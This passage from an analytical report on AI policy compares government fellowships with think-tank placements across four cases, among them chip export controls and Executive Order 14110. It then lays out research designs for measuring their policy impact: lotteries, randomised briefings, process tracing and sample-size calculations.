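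By late November, Obernolte hadn't agreed to Trahan's changes to the bill, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. She had published a summary of the new version but not the text. If the current Congress ends in January without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it with Democrats in charge.

A company's role in drafting a bill can easily stay hidden. In October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been quietly promoting its own AI safety bill to lawmakers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. Anthropic confirmed that the bill reflected policies it had been advocating since June. Nothing links it to Moran's bill or the Obernolte–Trahan draft. But if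 a member had introduced it before Politico found it, the official record would have shown only the member's name.

### Comparing the four cases

The table summarises what we know about each case. The two proposals in Congress share a row because their records have such similar gaps.

| Decision | Where the ideas came from | Who had the authority | People known to have worked in both settings | Position in early December 2026 |
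|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | CSET, a national commission and earlier controls | Commerce, with the White House | Matheny, Chhabra, Khan, Buchanan | Licences still required, but approved for many chips |
| Executive Order 14110 | White House staff, reportedly with RAND | President Biden | Matheny, Alstott, Buchanan | Revoked, but its threshold and testing centre survive |
| AI Action Plan | Trump's order, his advisers and public comments | The White House | Ball | Partly carried out, partly overtaken |
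| AI bills in Congress | State laws, a House task force and nonprofits | Congress | None publicly linked to the drafting | Not passed |

In the chip case, a think tank developed ideas before officials needed them, and some of its staff then moved to jobs where they could use those ideas. For the executive order, RAND reportedly helped with drafting after the White House had already made its decision. Ball did the work of both kinds of placement, one after the other. The bills may fit any of these patterns or none. The record names the members and their public supporters, but we can't tell from it whether a fellow, a lobbyist or a legislative director did the work that mattered.

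The first three cases give some support to both sides of the debate about placements. All three needed someone with formal power, and two changed sharply after an election gave that power to someone else. But people with think-tank experience took part in all three. That doesn't show that government and think-tank work are complementary, because Matheny might have been just as effective in the White House if CSET had never existed.

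These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often either route works. Three of them are included because they led to a policy, and historians and journalists rarely study proposals that failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that think tanks produced 100 serious proposals on AI and two became policy, while 20 government placements also led to two. Someone who looked only at the four successes would think the routes were equally good, although think-tank proposals had worked 2% of the time and placements 10%. The successes would look the same if there had been 20 proposals and 100 placements, but then think tanks would have had the higher success rate.

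Alstott's licensing proposal is one of the few failures we can see, and we know about it mainly because Politico obtained his email. Failures inside government are probably even harder to find. A fellow whose memo never reached the senator leaves no published paper, and the office has no reason to tell anyone. Even the unfinished bills are unusual, because they attracted far more attention than most of the roughly 150 AI bills members had introduced by spring 2026.

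## How the two questions could be tested

To learn how often either kind of placement works, researchers would have to follow everyone a programme placed, including the people who changed nothing, and compare them with comparable people it did not place. Nobody seems to have done this for AI policy. Programmes mostly publish figures on where their fellows work and how useful people found the programme.

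### What programmes have measured

*TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018) evaluated the programme's first three classes through interviews with ten fellows and seven of their managers. The Ford Foundation paid for the work, according to FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress*. Both groups thought the fellows were useful, and some fellows had taken on serious work within two months. Seven of the ten had worked on letters to agencies or companies and six on hearings, but only two on bills.

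One fellow noticed in their first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. That may have been a contribution to policy, but Shorr doesn't report whether the agency fixed the problem, or whether someone else would have spotted it. He interviewed nobody from an office without a fellow, and he says the project wasn't meant to probe for weaknesses. The evaluation has good advice for new fellows, but we can't use it to measure how much effect they had.

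When Founders Pledge assessed Horizon, it also relied on interviews, as well as on evidence that Horizon had placed all its fellows and that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon now puts the share who stayed at over 90%.

TechCongress considers an office hiring its fellow the clearest sign of success. By the end of 2025, 35 of its 130 fellows (27%) had become congressional staff, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers*. In 2018, the figure was two out of 13.

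Travis Moore, the founder, thinks these conversions matter a great deal. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), he estimates that a fellow who stays produces three times as much in the second year as in the first, nine times as much in the third and 27 times as much in the fourth. By that estimate, someone who stayed for four years would achieve 40 times as much as someone who left after one. Moore gives no data for the estimate, which seems far too optimistic. Crosson and colleagues found that offices scored only 17% higher when their most senior legislative aide had five more years of experience, although the score measured the whole office's results.

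Moore also points out that the Senate Judiciary Committee held four hearings on technology in the two years before Mark Zuckerberg testified in 2018, and 11 in the first months of the Congress that began in 2023. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the committee would probably have held more of them anyway.

There doesn't seem to be a published evaluation of how the AAAS fellowships as a whole affect policy. USAID's *2018-2022 Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* covers 133 AAAS fellows at the US foreign aid agency. Programme managers visited the fellows and asked their mentors how strongly they agreed that the fellow's scientific input was "evident in office work". The feedback was very positive, but the company that employed the fellows helped to collect it. AAAS reports that 88% of alumni gained lasting professional connections and 76% continued to advocate for specific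 policies, but neither figure shows that a policy changed.

The California Council on Science and Technology, which has placed 172 scientists with PhDs in the state's government since 2009, has come closer to asking the right question. For the first decade it hired outside evaluators to find out whether fellows' technical advice had helped to pass, improve or stop legislation. *15 Years of California's Science & Technology Policy Fellowship* (Alberts, Brady and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 67 former fellows, in which 89% said their office had changed course after they pointed out a technical misinterpretation, and 56% said this happened every week or month. The fellows were describing their own influence, and the paper's writers include people who founded and run the programme, but an evaluator could check each correction.

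When the Rita Allen Foundation (2020) reviewed fellowships that help scientists communicate with the public, many fellowship staff complained about the lack of evaluation.

### Why retention doesn't measure policy effect

Suppose one programme has 20 fellows who all stay in government and never change a decision. In another, half of the 20 fellows leave, but two fix definitions that would have exempted the most dangerous models from a law. The first programme has a retention rate of 100% and the second 50%, but the second does far more for policy.

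Retention also depends on who applied, since some fellows would have found a policy job anyway. And when a Senate office hires its fellow, the benefit is only how much better the fellow is than the person the office would otherwise have hired.

A measure on which nearly everyone succeeds is also useless for comparing placements. If all the fellows in both groups stay in policy, retention can't show which group achieved more. California's 89% figure has a similar problem. Evaluators need an outcome that only a minority of fellows achieve.

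### What to count instead

A better outcome is a verified policy contribution. We could define this as a change to a bill, rule, standard or enforcement decision that documents support, and that independent raters think probably wouldn't have happened within a year without the person placed. For frontier AI, evaluators could look for four kinds:

| Outcome | Example | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
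| Provision adopted | A final rule uses a proposed definition of a security incident | Successive drafts and the original proposal |
| Technical error corrected | A sponsor changes a clause that would have missed models under internal testing | A dated memo and the text before and after |
| Harmful provision stopped | A committee drops an exemption for dangerous models | The earlier draft and the advice against it |
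| Rule enforced | An agency penalises a company that hid an incident | Case records and published penalties |

Evaluators should also record how far each change got, because a better definition has less impact in a bill that fails than in one that becomes law. Checking after one, three and five years would catch proposals that had to wait for a policy window.

None of this shows whether a change was good. A separate panel, with members who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, could rate each change from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better) without knowing where it came from. The evaluators should publish all the ratings as well as the average. If two experts gave a licensing rule +2 and two gave it −2, the average would be zero, the same as for a change that all four thought trivial.

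### Comparing people

The simplest comparison group is applicants who narrowly missed a place. The applicant ranked 20th and the one ranked 21st are probably about equally able, so if only the first gets a place, later differences between them are mostly due to the fellowship. Evaluators could follow both for five years and count their policy contributions. This would be stricter than the Harvard People Lab's comparison of fellows with finalists who didn't take part, because some finalists are clearly stronger than others.

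The main flaw is that few applicants are near the acceptance cutoff. If ten accepted and ten rejected applicants a year were close enough to compare, a decade of data would give only 100 in each group. Some rejected applicants would also join another fellowship, which would make the first one look less useful. The comparison can test whether a fellowship helps but not which kind is better, since the people who apply to work in Congress may differ from those who apply to think tanks.

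A programme could compare the two kinds of placement directly by asking successful applicants whether they would be happy with either, and assigning those who say yes by lottery. The two groups would then differ only by chance, apart from their placements. Horizon's junior fellows couldn't take part, since only one track is open to them.

Senate offices could still turn down anyone the lottery picked, so the programme would have to assign people to a track and let them find a host within it. Some would end up in the other track. Evaluators should still compare people by the track they were assigned, because those who switch may be unusual. If a tenth of each group switched, the measured difference would be only 80% of the true one, and the study would need about 56% more people to detect it than if nobody switched.

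The result would apply only to people willing to take either placement.

### Comparing offices

A funder deciding whether to pay for another fellow needs to know what an office would do without one. The best comparison group is offices that asked for a fellow and didn't get one. Most Horizon fellows get several offers, so some offices that want a fellow from each class don't get one. Evaluators could compare offices with and without fellows by how many AI provisions each got adopted and how many errors each caught over the next two years.

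However, fellows often prefer a senator who already has a plan for AI legislation, and that senator might get more done than others even without a fellow. When a fellow likes two offices equally, the programme could toss a coin to decide which one gets the fellow and put the other on a waiting list for the next class. Any difference between the two offices before the second one's turn would then be due to the fellow or to chance. Kalla and Broockman have already run a randomised experiment with 191 congressional offices, to test whether donors get better access (*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*).

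Comparing offices that have a fellow with offices on the waiting list doesn't work for think-tank placements, because a think-tank researcher can brief both. A think tank could instead randomise the order in which it studies topics. Its staff might list 20 AI topics worth studying, choose ten by lottery to work on first, and check later which of the 20 had led to a change in policy. The main flaw is that one accident could make a single topic more important than the other 19 together.

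### Randomised briefings

Briefings are much easier to randomise than careers. The best examples are Adam Zelizer's experiments, mentioned earlier, in a state legislature he doesn't name. In *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), a staffer from the legislature's Veterans Caucus briefed 76 legislators on four bills each, which Zelizer had chosen at random from 16 bills to help veterans. He compared these with each legislator's other 12 bills, so the result can't be due to some legislators being keener on veterans' issues than others.

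Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had heard about in a briefing and 8.1% of the rest. After accounting for differences between legislators and between bills, the effect was 5.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 8.4.

One of the bills had a serious drafting error, which the staffer explained. Briefed legislators were about 17 points less likely to vote for it than other legislators. Zelizer finds this reassuring because it suggests that legislators consider a bill's quality and don't just support whatever a staffer describes. But the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so the briefings may have led some legislators to oppose a bill that was no longer flawed. The result could also be due to chance, since it comes from a single bill that Zelizer chose afterwards. Either way, it's a good reason to measure quality separately from influence.

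In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report the closest thing to a direct test of inside against outside advice. In the same legislature a year later, they randomly assigned 29 legislators to hear from a caucus staffer and 24 to hear from an outside advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned there. Another 28 heard from neither. Both men gave the same kind of information about veterans' bills.

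Legislators supported 26.7% of the bills the staffer was due to cover, 13.5% of those the advocate was due to cover and 16.3% of the rest. The staffer's figure is inflated because the lottery happened to give him more than his share of two popular bills. After adjusting for this, the staffer raised support by 4.0 points (standard error 3.1) and the advocate lowered it by 1.2 (standard error 2.1). Neither effect is clearly different from zero, and the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

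Camp and colleagues conclude that the information was influential when it came from the staffer, a stronger conclusion than the adjusted figures support. The experiment also used only one staffer and one advocate, so we can't separate the effect of their positions from how persuasive each man was. It tested briefings on bills already written, when it is too late for an outsider to supply the original idea.

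A version for AI could ask 20 government fellows and 20 think-tank researchers each to explain the same amendment to a few randomly chosen offices. State legislatures would allow a larger study. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a trial that put 3,034 state legislators in touch with researchers and sent them short briefs about COVID-19, with 1,016 others as the control group. The outcome was whether legislators used research-related language in their online posts, which is easy to collect but doesn't show whether the briefs affected legislation. An AI study should track what legislators do in office, as the Brazilian experiment did with mayors.

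All these experiments measure a briefing, which is a small part of either job. A fellow might be no better than a researcher at a 20-minute briefing but much more useful during a two-month negotiation.

### Following an idea through the documents

Software can compare a think tank's papers with later bills and rules, and find long shared phrases or unusual technical choices. It also needs to check everything else published before the bill, because a phrase that also appears in an older law probably came from that law. This method would easily match the threshold in California's SB 53 to the one in Biden's executive order, but it wouldn't show who first suggested the number. It also misses ideas that legislative lawyers have reworded, and it can't show whether the law would have been just as good without the paper.

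Process tracing can get further. Investigators take one decision, list the possible explanations, work out what evidence each would have left, and look for it. For example, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Bringing Knowledge Home* credits Barbara Damron, a nurse on a Senate fellowship in 2012–13, with a change to a bill governing which drugs nurse practitioners could prescribe. Damron may have been decisive, but a nursing association or another office could have asked for the same change.

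Suppose the investigators start by thinking there is a 20% chance that the fellow was decisive. They then find an email in which she proposed the new wording before it appeared in any draft. They would expect to find such an email in 60% of cases where the fellow was decisive and in 10% of the others. The chance that she was decisive is now

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

If they had searched a complete archive and found no such email, the chance would have fallen to 10%. These numbers are invented, and real investigators would have to make their own estimates. Writing those estimates down beforehand makes it harder to treat every discovery as proof that the fellow mattered.

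Two or more raters should judge the evidence on each placement with names and workplaces removed, because a rater who believes that only insiders matter could otherwise give fellows too much credit. This won't always hide the source, since a committee memo doesn't look like a think-tank report. A more serious flaw is that the evidence will often be better for researchers than for fellows, because think tanks publish much more of their work and offices may refuse to share drafts and emails.

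### How many people a study needs

Suppose 10% of people in one kind of placement make a verified policy contribution and 20% in the other do. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

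For 10% and 20%, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 200. The table shows how long a study would take with 35 new people a year, half in each kind of placement. Horizon and TechCongress together place about 35 people a year.

| Success rates | People per group | Years at 35 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 60 | 3.4 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 11.4 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 39 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 65 |

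A study that began in 2027 would place its 400th person in 2038. By then, many of the decisions it was supposed to improve may already have been made. But it could show within about four years whether one kind of placement succeeds three times as often as the other. The last row is the most worrying, because real success rates may well be as low as 2%. Doubling that rate would be a big improvement, but no existing programme could detect it.

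Testing whether the two kinds of placement are complementary is harder still. Researchers would have to compare the four situations described earlier, with neither placement, only a government one, only a think-tank one, or both. They would have to compare offices or policy subjects, since a person can't be in both placements at once. To measure the average effect of adding a fellow, they can compare half of these units with the other half. To measure complementarity, they have to compare two differences between four smaller groups, which doubles the standard error. They therefore need four times as many units to detect an effect of the same size, or about 1,600 instead of 400.

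If success rates were 10% with neither placement, 20% with either one and 40% with both, the study would need a slightly larger sample, about 2,000. Congress has only 535 voting members. If the complementarity were half as large as the average effect of a fellow, the study would need about 16 times the original sample.

Zelizer's experiments show that briefings allow a cheaper test. He assigned briefings at random, so some legislators had one, some had an office mate who had one, and others had both or neither. Having both increased legislators' support for bills by more than the separate effects combined, so the briefing and the office mate were complements. But both sources were inside the legislature, so we can't assume the same for a Senate fellow and a think-tank researcher.

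### When one office affects another

All these calculations assume that a fellow affects only their own office. Zelizer's results suggest this is wrong. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) estimates that the effect on a legislator's office mates was 80% as large as the effect on the legislator who received the information. Statisticians call this kind of spillover interference.

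Interference can hide most of a fellow's effect. Suppose a fellow raises an office's success rate from 10% to 20%, and an office on the waiting list gains 80% as much because its staff talk to the fellow. Evaluators would compare 20% with 18% and conclude that the fellow added 2 percentage points instead of 10. They would need about 6,000 offices in each group to detect that difference.

The 80% figure is very uncertain. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (2018) gives adjusted effects for the second of his two experiments: 4.4 points (standard error 3.7) for the staffer's own briefings and 6.4 points (standard error 3.0) for office mates. Most of these legislators shared rooms with people they had chosen, so staff in separate congressional offices may influence each other less.

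Fellows can also interfere with other offices on purpose. One TechCongress fellow whom Shorr interviewed phoned offices that were working on technology proposals the fellow thought misguided, and sometimes persuaded them to change direction. If those offices were in the comparison group, the fellow would be partly responsible for their results. Interference can also exaggerate a fellow's effect. A committee may have time for only one AI amendment, so adopting a fellow's amendment could push out an equally good one from an office on the waiting list.

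Evaluators can reduce the problem by comparing offices that rarely work together, or by randomising whole committees instead of single offices. Congress has few committees, so randomising them makes the sample much smaller. At a minimum, evaluators should record which offices share bills, staff and friends before the study begins, then check whether comparison offices with close links to a fellow do better than the others.

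### A plan that could start in 2027

Horizon, TechCongress and a few think tanks could agree on one definition of a policy contribution and publish it, along with the comparisons they intend to make, before Horizon's next fellows choose their host offices. This would stop anyone from later picking the figure that looked best and presenting it as the original goal.

Each programme would then keep the same records: who applied, which offers each fellow received, which offices wanted a fellow but did not get one, and what each fellow worked on. Think-tank researchers would keep these records too. Where fellows were willing, the programmes would choose between tracks by lottery and between offices by coin toss. A university team would collect the evidence and hide its source from the raters.

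Pooling is essential because most programmes are too small to provide much evidence alone. AAAS's *Program History* lists 281 fellows in the 2024–25 class, enough for a large study of scientists in government, but few of them work on frontier AI and none are in think tanks. Think-tank fellows will be in short supply, since Horizon is the only large fellowship described here that offers both kinds of placement. Think tanks could add their own junior researchers to the pooled records, although those researchers wouldn't have been assigned by lottery.

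The study should use placements that funders are already paying for. At Horizon's 2027 rates, 400 new one-year fellowships would cost about $60 million in salaries, benefits and development money, not counting the evaluation.

A funder who asks for monthly reports on a fellow's influence over AI bills could appear to be directing the work, which the Senate's ethics rules are meant to prevent. The university team should not show funders individual records and should publish only combined results. Fellows who know their contributions are being counted may also push their own ideas when their senator needs something else. It would help to count the errors they corrected and the provisions they stopped, and to ask supervisors whether the work served the office.

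The first two classes would be too small to compare the two kinds of placement, but they would show how often anyone makes a verified contribution, whether raters agree with each other, and how many offices will share documents. Meanwhile, the researchers could run a randomised briefing experiment in a few months.

### What each result would imply

The results could change what funders do in different ways:

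| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Fellows assigned to government make more contributions of equal or better quality | Send more of the people who would accept either placement to government |
| Researchers assigned to think tanks do better | Send more of them to think tanks, especially those with experienced supervisors |
| Offices with fellows do no better than offices on the waiting list, and interference is small | Pay for fewer fellows, or choose different offices |
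| Both placements together achieve more than their separate effects predict | Pay for both on the same subject |
| Both together achieve less than their separate effects predict | Pay mostly for the better kind, or put the two on different subjects |
| One kind makes more contributions, but the panel rates them as harmful | Improve selection and training before adding places |

A result of "no clear difference" would be more informative with a larger sample. With 200 people in each group and success rates around 15%, the 95% interval would extend about 7 percentage points either side of the estimate. Even if the estimate were zero, one kind of placement could still be 7 points better, which is a large difference relative to a 15% success rate. A funder could reasonably rule out a gap of 20 points and let candidates choose the placement that suits them. With only 30 people in each group, the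 interval would extend about 18 points either side, and the funder would learn almost nothing about which kind is better.
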